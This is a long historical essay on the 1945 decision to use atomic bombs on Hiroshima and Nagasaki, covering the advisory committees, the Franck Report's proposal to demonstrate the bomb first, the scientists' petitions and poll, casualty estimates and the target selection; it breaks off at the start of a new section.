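# The decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the proposal to demonstrate the bomb first, and its use as a precedent for new weapons

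## The bomb, the war and the people who decided

The United States dropped atomic bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945, in the last days of the Second World War. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Earlier that summer, some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb had asked the American government to demonstrate it to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island, or at least to warn Japan of it. The government did neither. Historians have argued about that choice for decades, and writers on artificial intelligence and on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision) now cite it as a precedent. Much of the argument depends on who knew what, and when, between 25 April, when President Truman learned the full scope of the project, and 15 August, when Japan announced its surrender.

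### The Manhattan Project and its two bombs

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme, with British help, to build an atomic bomb. It grew out of a fear among scientists who had fled Nazi rule that their former colleagues in Germany would turn nuclear fission, discovered in 1938, into a weapon. One of these scientists, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, worked with Albert Einstein on a 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. The US Army later took over the work. From the autumn of 1942 its planners expected to have a usable bomb by the summer of 1945, according to the Army's account, the Manhattan Engineer District's *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946). Their estimate of the chance of success rose from about 60% to above 90% by June 1945. Germany had surrendered by then, leaving Japan as the only enemy.

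The project produced two types of bomb. Each had to bring together enough fissile metal, quickly enough, for a chain reaction to release a great deal of energy before the explosion scattered the material. The uranium bomb, "Little Boy", worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium-235 into another. *Little Boy and Fat Man*, a page of the Atomic Archive, explains why this method would not work for plutonium. The plutonium contained some plutonium-240, an isotope that often splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. In a gun, those neutrons would have started the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully met, and most of the energy would have been lost. The plutonium bomb, "Fat Man", therefore used implosion, in which a shell of high explosive squeezed a sphere of plutonium until it was dense enough to go critical.

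Field tests with the uranium prototype had eased doubts enough that Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed both weapons, saw no need for a full-scale trial, according to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was therefore the first of its type to be detonated. The laboratory's scientists were less sure of the implosion design, so they tested it in the desert on 16 July, in the explosion known as the Trinity test.

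### The war against Japan in mid-1945

Japan was losing badly. American troops landed in April on Okinawa, the last large island on the way to the Japanese home islands, and fought there until June. More than nine in ten of the roughly 117,000 defenders died. Blockade and sinkings had reduced Japan's merchant fleet to about a tenth of its 1941 size, and food was running short. American bombers had firebombed more than sixty cities by August, killing an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March alone.

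None of this had made Japan surrender. In early July an Allied intelligence estimate described a society under "tremendous strain" and an army that was still Japan's "greatest military asset". Burr (2005) includes the estimate in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified papers that is the fullest single source for the American side. On 18 June Truman had gone over the invasion plan with his military chiefs. The invasion was to begin on 1 November with a landing on Kyushu, the southernmost of the main islands.

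The Soviet Union was still neutral in the Pacific, but Stalin had promised his allies at the Yalta conference in February that he would enter the war against Japan. Tokyo did not know of this promise, and in July the Japanese foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, was trying to enlist Moscow as a mediator. American officials could follow the attempt because their codebreakers were reading his cables, in a programme code-named Magic. The decision to stop fighting lay with the six members of the Supreme War Council, who all had to agree, and in the last resort with Emperor Hirohito.

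The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, with no agreed terms for Japan. This left the emperor's fate open, and US officials disagreed about whether to keep it that way. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo who was then acting Secretary of State, wanted a public promise that the throne would survive. A draft of the Allied ultimatum contained such a promise, but James Byrnes, the new Secretary of State, opposed it, and it was removed.

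The United States, Britain and China issued the ultimatum, the Potsdam Declaration, on 26 July, during the Allied conference at Potsdam, near Berlin. They called for the unconditional surrender of all Japanese armed forces and said the alternative was "prompt and utter destruction". They did not mention the atomic bomb or give any assurance about the dynasty, though Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had pressed for such an assurance until two days before. Stalin was at the conference but did not sign. Burr notes that Truman and Churchill had not asked him to. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told journalists in Tokyo that Japan could only ignore the declaration.

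### The people and the committees

Harry Truman had been president only since 12 April, when Roosevelt died. On 25 April, Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, briefed him on the bomb. Stimson was the civilian head of the department that ran the project, and historians of all views have drawn heavily on his diary. General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, was Groves's superior. Byrnes had influence with Truman and represented him in discussions of the bomb before becoming Secretary of State in July.

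Two committees did most of the preparatory work. In the spring, Groves set up the Target Committee of officers and scientists to choose the cities. According to *The Interim Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014), the Target Committee looked for important targets that were in urban areas more than three miles across, vulnerable to blast damage, and likely to still be unbombed in August. Groves explained that using unbombed cities would allow the bomb's effects to be measured accurately. In May the committee proposed Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama, the Kokura arsenal and Niigata. Stimson removed Kyoto, the old imperial capital, against Groves's wishes and with Truman's support. Nagasaki was added only in late July.

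Stimson created the Interim Committee, whose members were almost all civilians. Byrnes represented Truman on it. The other members included Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, and three scientist-administrators, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. Its formal task was to advise on wartime secrecy, publicity and the post-war control of atomic energy, but it also discussed the use of the bomb, and on 1 June it recommended dropping it on Japan without warning. Groves later said the committee existed less to give advice than to show the public that soldiers had not made the decision alone. This is one participant's view, and Groves had little patience with civilian oversight, but it has contributed to a long argument about how much the committee really decided.

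Four physicists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel: J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos; Enrico Fermi; Ernest Lawrence; and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. The museum suggests that the panel also served to calm discontent among the project's scientists. Its examples of that discontent, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, date from June and July, after the panel had begun to meet, so they cannot have prompted the panel's creation. The discontent may well have been older, though.

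Most of that discontent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, which Arthur Compton directed. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group there that wrote the Franck Report, which proposed a demonstration instead of a surprise attack. Szilard contributed to the report and later circulated a petition to the president. Groves distrusted him enough to keep him under surveillance. Neither Franck nor Szilard sat on any body that advised the president, and their papers had to pass through people who did not share their view, beginning with Compton, who added his own doubts when he sent the Franck Report to Stimson.

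The Truman Library Institute's *The Bombing of Hiroshima* (2025) states that there is no known written instruction from Truman to use the bomb. The closest is a handwritten note of 31 July, which concerned the release of a public statement. Groves drafted the military's operational directive, Marshall and Stimson approved it from Potsdam, and General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed it on 25 July. It named four cities and provided for further bombs "as soon as made ready", so the attack on Nagasaki needed no second order.

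### Chronology, 25 April to 15 August 1945

Most of these dates come from the documents in Burr's collection.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April | Stimson and Groves brief Truman on the bomb |
| Late April | The Target Committee holds its first meeting |
| 9 May | The Interim Committee holds its first meeting |
| 10–11 May | The Target Committee ranks the candidate cities |
| 31 May–1 June | The Interim Committee discusses the bomb's use and makes its recommendation |
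| 12 June | Arthur Compton forwards the Franck Report to Stimson |
| 16 June | The Scientific Panel advises early military use |
| 18 June | Truman reviews the plan to land on Kyushu on 1 November |
| 21 June | The Interim Committee reaffirms its advice |
| 27 June | Bard dissents and asks for a preliminary warning to Japan |
| 12 July | A Magic summary reports the emperor's wish for Soviet help in ending the war |
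| 16 July | Trinity test in New Mexico |
| 17 July | Date of Szilard's petition, which Truman never sees |
| 24 July | Truman agrees with Stimson that Kyoto will not be a target |
| 25 July | Handy signs the directive; its targets are Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki |
| 26 July | The United States, Britain and China issue the Potsdam Declaration |
| 31 July | The Hiroshima bomb is ready and waits for suitable weather |
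| 6 August | Hiroshima, 8:15 a.m. |
| 8 August | The Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
| 9 August | Nagasaki, 11:02 a.m., after the crew gives up on Kokura, the primary target |
| 10 August | Japan offers to surrender on the Potsdam terms, with a reservation about the emperor |
| 14 August | Hirohito decides to accept the Allied terms |
| 15 August | Japan announces its surrender |

### The yields and the dead

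A kiloton, the unit for the force of a nuclear explosion, is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. Malik's Los Alamos study, *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, puts Hiroshima at 15 kilotons, give or take 20%, and Nagasaki at 21, give or take 10%. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, the Japanese-American institute that studies the survivors' health, gives 16 and 21 in *A Brief Description* (2014), both within those margins. An older figure of 20 kilotons for Hiroshima, which still circulates, goes back to Truman's announcement of the bombing. Physicists at Los Alamos knew it was too high, according to Physics Today's *Hiroshima bomb's explosive yield less than reported*, and it may have come from the Trinity test, which used a different type of bomb.

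The number of deaths is much less certain. By the end of 1945 the bombs had killed about 90,000 to 150,000 people in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki. Most of them were civilians.

The lower end for Hiroshima is close to a count of named victims. City investigators have tried since 1979 to establish what happened to each person who was there, and by 2013 they had confirmed 88,978 deaths up to 31 December 1945, according to Tanaka's *Investigation by City of Hiroshima puts A-bomb death toll …* (2013). This is best read as a minimum, because whole families died and left nobody to report them, and many records burned or never existed. The upper end comes from the city's official estimate of 140,000, plus or minus 10,000, which a panel of experts derived from census and military records. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Why don't we know the exact death toll from the bombing?* (2018)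 explains that the city needed a figure in 1976 for an appeal to the United Nations against nuclear weapons. That purpose is a reason to examine the method, but not in itself to doubt the number. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, working for a different purpose, says only that there were more than 110,000 deaths.

The earliest American figures, in the Army's 1946 account, were far lower, at 66,000 dead in Hiroshima and 39,000 in Nagasaki. Part of the difference comes from when the deaths were counted. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, the prefectural police had also announced 66,000 deaths up to the end of August, and by 30 November their count had risen to 78,150, with 13,983 people missing. If the Army's Hiroshima figure comes from the August count, it leaves out most of those who died of radiation sickness in the autumn.

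Another part of the gap comes from different counts of who was in the city. The Army used a population of about 255,000, based on ration registers. The City of Hiroshima now puts the number present at about 350,000, including soldiers, people from nearby towns whom the authorities had brought in to clear buildings, and Koreans, Taiwanese and Chinese, some of them conscripted labourers. The larger population explains only part of the gap. The Army's figures imply that roughly 26% of those present died, and the same rate applied to 350,000 people gives about 91,000 deaths, some 50,000 fewer than the city's estimate.

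The official figure for deaths in Nagasaki is 73,884, but the City of Nagasaki's *At 11:02 a.m. August 9, 1945* concedes that no accurate count exists. The bombing had paralysed the city's administration, many of the injured died after fleeing elsewhere, and doctors who knew nothing of radiation recorded other causes of death. An older version of the Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* gives a range of 60,000 to 80,000 deaths within two to four months.

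### What the dispute is about

Some argue that the United States should have given a technical demonstration, an explosion before observers where few or no people would die, or at least a warning. Others argue that only a surprise attack on a city could have ended the war quickly. Critics of both views point to ways of ending the war without the bomb, such as a promise about the emperor or the Soviet entry into the war, while a number of historians doubt that anyone in 1945 really chose among these options. The term "military demonstration" can be confusing because in 1945 it could include a first attack on a Japanese city meant chiefly to impress. The main disagreements are over whether anyone could have staged a demonstration in time, whether it would have swayed the leaders in Tokyo, how many people would have died because of a delay, and whether American restraint would have slowed the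 arms race that followed.

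## The case for showing the bomb before using it

The proposal for a demonstration came late, in June 1945, and grew out of an older worry. Since 1943, a few physicists who knew of the Manhattan Project had been thinking less about Japan than about the Soviet Union and what would happen once rival powers both had the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised this worry with Roosevelt and Churchill a year before scientists in Chicago proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

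### Early dissent

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the bomb project after reaching England. He expected the wartime alliance to break up after the war and an arms race to follow. Oppenheimer described Bohr's remedy in lectures of 1963 and 1964, which The New York Review of Books published in shortened form. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin about shared responsibility for atomic energy while the two countries were still allies. He also wanted an "open world", in which no state could keep secret anything that threatened the others. A public announcement would come only if the bomb worked, and only after some understanding with Moscow. In March 1945 he warned that an approach after the competition had begun might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

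Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, told Roosevelt of Bohr's ideas early in 1944, and Bohr took an encouraging message back to London. Churchill saw him for half an hour on 16 May. Bohr's son Aage, who was present, remembered Churchill lecturing them "like schoolboys", according to *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*, an online essay by johnw. Six days later, in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), Bohr warned the prime minister of what the weapon could do to relations between states. Oppenheimer knew of no reply. Roosevelt was friendlier. He and Bohr talked for an hour and a half on 26 August, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged. In a memorandum prepared for Roosevelt and dated 3 July, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), Bohr had warned that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

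The encouragement lasted less than a month. On 19 September, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected a suggestion to tell the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed a private talk with one ally. Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that they might use the bomb on the Japanese "after mature consideration", and that Japan should be warned that the bombardment would continue until it surrendered. This reads more naturally as a warning to be given after the first bomb than before it.

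Roosevelt may never have been as receptive as Bohr believed. Three days after the agreement, Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Talks with Bohr about a coming arms race added to his unease. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later asked colleagues who had shared his motive why they stayed. Most often they said they had wanted to see whether the calculations would come true. Some had thought a quick end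 to the war with Japan would save American lives, and others had feared for their careers.

This story is a little too simple. Rotblat first published it in 1985, and he cautioned that he had left out personal matters of some importance. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British had their own reasons for wanting him gone. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, Groves feared that foreign scientists would carry secrets home, and the head of the British team could avoid a quarrel by removing members who were not British. Groves's remark cannot have been decisive by itself, since Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. His departure could not start a debate at Los Alamos, because the security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

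Szilard at first favored using the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he urged Vannevar Bush in January 1944 to speed up the work. He reasoned that unless the bomb was used in the war, the public would not grasp its power and would not make the sacrifices that peace required. By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and he no longer knew what the work was for. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on the danger of an arms race, but Roosevelt died before he could read it. In a passage quoted in Byers (2002), *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Szilard predicted that an enemy would not need aircraft, because agents could smuggle bombs ashore in peacetime, drive them into American cities by truck and set them off later.

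Truman's staff instead sent Szilard to Byrnes, then a private citizen in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They met in late May, joined by the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, the associate director of the Met Lab. Szilard's account of the conversation, taped years later, is in *Reminiscences*. He recalled telling Byrnes that using the bomb on Japan could soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power. Byrnes answered that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard thought it very unlikely that so vast a country lacked even low-grade ore. He wanted the bomb kept secret, and therefore untested, until the government had a policy for the post-war world. Byrnes replied that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

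Szilard and Byrnes disagreed most about how the bomb would affect Soviet behaviour. Soviet troops had moved into Hungary and Romania, and Byrnes thought that showing American military power might make Moscow "more manageable". He added that Szilard, as a Hungarian, surely would not want the Russians to stay in Hungary indefinitely. Szilard did not, but he was thinking of an arms race that could destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union. In retrospect he granted Byrnes one point, saying that governments make policy only under pressure and that a secret bomb would have put the government under none.

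Szilard saw Oppenheimer in Washington on the way home. Oppenheimer wanted to tell the Russians in advance that the United States would use the bomb on Japanese cities, and he asked Szilard if they wouldn't then understand. Szilard remembered answering, "They'll understand it only too well."

### The premises of the Franck Report

The Army was furious about the visit to Byrnes. Szilard recalled that Compton set up Franck's committee to calm the uproar by giving the discussion a regular channel. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) instead attributes the committee to Compton having told the Met Lab that the Interim Committee had recommended bombing Japan without warning. Byers doubts that he did. If she is right, Franck's committee did not know it was arguing against a recommendation already made. Its seven members included Szilard and the chemist Glenn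 Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted their report, dated 11 June, and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began its argument by saying it was foolish to hope that secrecy could protect the United States for more than a few years. It said that physicists everywhere knew the basic facts of fission. The British knew as much as the Americans, apart from some engineering processes, and the French could catch up quickly. Soviet scientists had understood the implications in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Secrecy would be harder to keep in peacetime, because the project's scientists would scatter to universities and many would continue working on related problems.

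Relying on a monopoly of uranium looked no safer. The West controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia. Because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, the committee would not risk American security on the assumption that it had no large reserves. Byrnes, relying on Groves, had told Szilard the opposite about two weeks earlier.

The committee thought the United States could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but that this would not make it safe, because atomic war favoured the attacker more than any other kind of war did. A rival who feared being outgunned might be even more tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand. The committee expected that in ten years a bomb might contain 20 kilograms of fissile material, of which 6% would undergo fission before the explosion blew the rest apart. Such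 a bomb would have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT and could destroy about three square miles of a city. Larger bombs, still weighing less than a ton, might destroy more than ten square miles. An attacker with ten tons of fissile material could devastate at least 500 square miles. The committee thought it would be easy to pick out a hundred American districts of five square miles each whose loss would be a staggering blow. Without a treaty, the only protection it saw was to break up the big cities and disperse the country's industry, and it admitted that a government with unlimited power over its people would find this easier.

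The Franck Report predicted that the nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Here "demonstration" means any event that would reveal the bomb, including an attack on Japan. The report estimated that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American lead (the Soviet Union took four to test its first bomb) and eight to ten to draw level.

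The remaining option was international control. The committee assumed that every great power would want it because each had cities to lose. Even the Soviet leaders, it reasoned, would shudder at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad, so only a lack of mutual trust could stand in the way. The assumption that every power would want international control is probably the weakest premise in the report. The committee inferred what Stalin would want from what he had to lose, and it offered no evidence about Soviet policy.

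The signatories wrote that no "paper agreement" would be enough. They proposed that resident inspectors ration uranium ore at the mines, so that no country could get enough to separate fissile material on a large scale. This would also have ruled out nuclear power. States that trusted one another more could instead allow unlimited production and keep an exact account of every pound of uranium. These states might also dilute the purified material with other isotopes, so that a country that broke the agreement would need two or three years to make bombs from it. Each scheme required governments to give up some sovereignty, which the signatories did not expect them to do for a partner they distrusted.

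The first use of the bomb mattered so much to the committee because a country that had secretly built such a weapon and then suddenly released it would have trouble persuading others that it wanted to abolish it. The Russians would be shocked, and so would neutrals and even allies. The committee weighed this loss against a military gain that it considered doubtful, because ordinary bombing was already reducing the big Japanese cities to ashes and Japan was still fighting. The committee did not claim that a demonstration in a desert would make Japan surrender, and a sceptic could object that if destroying a city might not do so, a demonstration seems even less likely to.

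The committee cited poison gas as a precedent. The United States had large stocks of it but did not use them, and polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using gas even if it would shorten the war against Japan. The committee conceded that gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets and that the public's horror of it was partly irrational. It still doubted that Americans, once they knew what atomic explosives did, would want their country to be the first to use them.

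The Franck Report also used the example of poison gas to answer Byrnes's point about money, which Szilard had presumably passed on. It argued that people who accepted unused stocks of gas would understand that a country sometimes builds a weapon only for an extreme emergency, and that the plants could produce power and radioactive materials in peacetime. But other countries had gas too, so fear of retaliation may explain the restraint just as well as public feeling does, whereas nobody could have retaliated with an atomic bomb in 1945.

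Some people found it odd that scientists who had started the project were now reluctant to use the bomb. The committee explained that the scientists had started it because they feared a German bomb, which was also Rotblat's reason.

### Showing the bomb or hiding it

Franck's committee argued that an early surprise attack on Japan was unwise whether or not international control was attainable, which it did not claim to know.

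If international control was attainable, the committee argued, the United States should set off the bomb "on the desert or a barren island" before representatives of all the United Nations. In June 1945 that name still meant the wartime alliance, whose delegates were meeting in San Francisco to found the organisation. The United States could then tell the world that it had possessed such a weapon and had not used it, and that it was ready to renounce it if others would join in supervising it. The intended audience was the Allies, above all the Soviet Union, and the committee did not suggest inviting any Japanese. The Scientific Panel advised on 16 June that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, but ending the war was not the committee's main purpose in proposing one.

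The committee would still have allowed the bombing of Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or at least evacuate a named area. Other countries would then share the responsibility. This part of the proposal is easy to forget because later readers often take the report as a plea never to use the bomb.

If control was out of reach and an arms race was certain, the committee thought even a demonstration might be a mistake. Rivals would enter the race reluctantly if they could only guess whether the bomb worked, and a demonstration would show them that the effort was worth making. The committee also had a technical reason for waiting. The United States had spent about three years on the first stage of production, which depended on the rare isotope uranium-235. It was now close to a second stage, the conversion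 of common uranium and thorium into fissile material, which could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. The committee argued that it would be better for the race to start after that.

This advice to wait is the less familiar half of the report, and its argument is weaker. The signatories saw that Congress might not pay for further work on a bomb nobody had seen, and that other governments might hear rumours of it, start their own projects and trust the United States less for having hidden it. A more immediate problem was the Trinity test, which was five weeks away. Szilard had told Byrnes that even a test would reveal the secret. The two halves of the report also call for opposite actions, showing the bomb and hiding it, and the committee gave the government no way to decide which situation it was in.

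In his covering note to Stimson, Compton also complained that the committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He added that without its use in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. Byers calls the charge about lives mistaken, and the committee did mention saving American lives, a benefit it thought later losses might outweigh. But it gave no estimate, and it did not mention the Japanese or the people under Japanese occupation who would die if the war went on. Compton's point about warning the world was one Szilard had made to Bush in January 1944. A public demonstration, unlike keeping the bomb secret, would have provided at least some of that warning.

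Franck took the report to Washington himself on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that the secretary was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it.

### What the Army cut

Rabinowitch asked in January 1946 for permission to publish the report, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it in May. By then Manhattan Project officers had required eight changes, which Wellerstein (2012) traced in the archives in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Some of the changes concerned technical secrets. The officers removed references to thorium, which Groves had been secretly trying to buy up. They also changed "million" to "thousand" in the committee's statement that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, probably because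 the larger figure hinted at the hydrogen bomb.

The officers had no such excuse for other cuts. They removed the sentence that called the way of first revealing the weapon perhaps fateful, the warning that a surprise attack could destroy all chance of an agreement, and the closing appeal to treat the bomb's use as a matter of long-range policy. The committee had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", which the officers softened to "considerations, merely, of military tactics". Readers in 1946 could still find the main conclusion in the summary, but they lost some of the reasoning behind it. The printed version also lacked the passage on the second stage of production, though Wellerstein could not find out who had removed it.

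Ink and typed x's covered one sentence, just after the passage on the fear of Germany, so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it on microfilm. In 2014 he deciphered it from an original copy. The committee had feared that an early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany". He is sure of every word except "nascent". Wellerstein thinks most of the censorship was political, and the timing supports him. In early 1946, Congress was debating civilian control of atomic energy, and a government committee was drafting a plan for international control.

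### The petitions

By July, Szilard had given up hope of stopping the attack, but he wanted as many of the project's scientists as possible to go on record against it on moral grounds. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed his first petition, dated 3 July. Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, called atomic bombs primarily a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities". He pointed out that the American air force was already using methods against Japan that Americans had condemned a few years earlier, when the Germans used them on English cities. He asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He wrote that the United States might have to re-examine its position if the Allies published their terms and Japan still refused to surrender, but he left this exception out of the request at the end.

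Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support, and 70 people, including him, signed the version of 17 July. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) moved the exception into the request. It asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had made its terms public in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender, and that Truman then decide in light of the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard dropped the comparison with German bombing and added an argument close to the Franck Report's, that the American lead carried an obligation of restraint and that violating it would make atomic weapons harder to control. The signers ranged from Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist, to junior chemists and a technician. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

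Neither version asks for a demonstration, although later accounts often confuse the petitions with the Franck Report. The condition in the second petition concerns the peace terms and does not require the United States to tell Japan about the bomb. The Potsdam Declaration and Tokyo's dismissal of it arguably met this condition before the end of the month, though the declaration's terms were hardly detailed on the point that mattered most to Tokyo, since they left out the emperor's future. According to Byers, Szilard told an interviewer in 1960 that a demonstration had not been the real issue. He thought that forcing an end to the war by threatening violence was as immoral as doing so by using it, and that negotiation could have made both unnecessary.

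The petition that asked for a demonstration came from Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Howard Gest, who had signed it as a young chemist, went to the National Archives in 1989 and counted 67 signatures. He prints the text in his memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The signers wrote that before any unrestricted use of the weapon, the United States should describe and demonstrate its powers and give the Japanese nation time to consider the consequences of fighting on. They believed this would make the bomb more effective in the current war and help prevent future ones. Gest also found a petition of 13 July with 18 signatures. Counting the Chicago signers, roughly 150 people signed the petitions, none of which reached Truman.

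### The Chicago poll

Compton also wanted to know what the rest of the Met Lab thought. At his suggestion, Farrington Daniels, a chemist there, had eight section chiefs show five options to the members of their groups. Each member put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes. He did not poll two units, and the votes came from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the others.

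| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective, militarily, in bringing prompt surrender at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
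| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The date of the vote is uncertain. The online transcription of Daniels's memo gives the date as "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. If the weekday is right, the vote took place on 12 or 19 July. The Trinity test fell between those two Thursdays, so the voters may or may not have known that the implosion design worked.

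The result is harder to interpret because 69 people chose the second option, "a military demonstration in Japan", and nobody defined the phrase for them. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an Army officer on the project, added the first two options together and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found 72% in favour of a demonstration followed by a new chance to surrender. Both sums are right, although Gest calls the magazine's figure correct and Nichols's account inaccurate.

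Some of those 69 may have pictured a bomb dropped on open country or an isolated base, where the Japanese would see its power and few would die. The words "before full use" suggest this, since they imply a lesser use first. Others may have pictured an attack on a real target, perhaps a city, followed by a pause. The word "military" supports this reading, because the next option on the ballot was an "experimental" demonstration. If so, the bombing of Hiroshima was close to what they voted for, although the United States waited only three days before bombing Nagasaki.

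We cannot determine from the ballots how many people held each view, but the 58 who chose one of the last three options, 39% of the total, clearly rejected a first use on Japan. Only three voted for secrecy without use, the option closest to what the Franck committee advised if control proved impossible.

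## The case for bombing a city without warning

Only 23 of the 150 people who voted at the Met Lab wanted to go straight to the most effective military use of the bomb, but nearly all the government's advisers agreed with those 23. Their best argument was that a shock might bring a quick surrender, while more damage of the kind Japan had already suffered probably would not. American bombers had burned one Japanese city after another since March, and Japan was still fighting. If one aircraft destroyed a city with one bomb, and nobody in Tokyo knew how many more bombs there were, the leaders who wanted peace would have a much stronger case for ending the war. An explosion on an empty island would leave Japan's leaders guessing what the weapon did to people and buildings, and those who wanted to fight on could play it down. More people would also die during every week spent arranging a demonstration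 and waiting for an answer.

Parts of this argument predate the demonstration proposal it was later used against. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves (1945) told Stimson on 23 April that the weapon should be decisive in winning the war more quickly and would save American lives and money. He also thought that an American lead in atomic weapons would make the country safer and peace more likely. The Franck committee denied this seven weeks later.

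### Why the planners wanted a city

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History lists six uses for the bomb considered that spring, including supporting the invasion troops, demonstrating it before observers or on a military target, and attacking a city with or without warning. By the time the Target Committee met in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May, its members were mostly discussing which city to bomb.

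They preferred a large urban area because they thought of the bomb chiefly as a blast weapon and nobody knew how big the blast would be. In its summary of the meetings, the Target Committee (1945) allowed for a blast equal to 5,000 to 15,000 tons of high explosive from the uranium bomb and only 700 to 5,000 tons from the plutonium bomb. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons. The crew might also miss. A weak or badly aimed bomb could leave an isolated base almost intact, so the committee agreed that any "small and strictly military objective" had to lie within a much larger area that blast could damage. Such a bomb could still damage a city more than three miles across. The same reasoning counted against Tokyo. Malloy (2009) reports in *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in the decision, that the committee had dismissed Tokyo in April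 as "practically all bombed and burned out".

The committee also considered psychological effects very important. It wanted the greatest possible effect on Japan, and it wanted the first use to be "sufficiently spectacular" for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance once the news came out. Kyoto ranked first partly because the committee thought its people, living in an intellectual centre, would be better able to understand the bomb's significance. Hiroshima was small enough for one bomb to destroy much of it, and the nearby hills might focus the blast. The members also discussed the emperor's palace, but declined to recommend it because it had the least strategic value of any target, despite being the most famous.

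On this evidence, the physical argument was much better than the psychological one. Malloy points out that the committee apparently never asked how killing the educated people of Kyoto would lead the government in Tokyo to surrender. But the physical argument only concerns how to make sure a bomb destroys its target, not whether the first bomb had to destroy a city. It was not the committee's job to decide that.

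### From Marshall's naval base to a war plant

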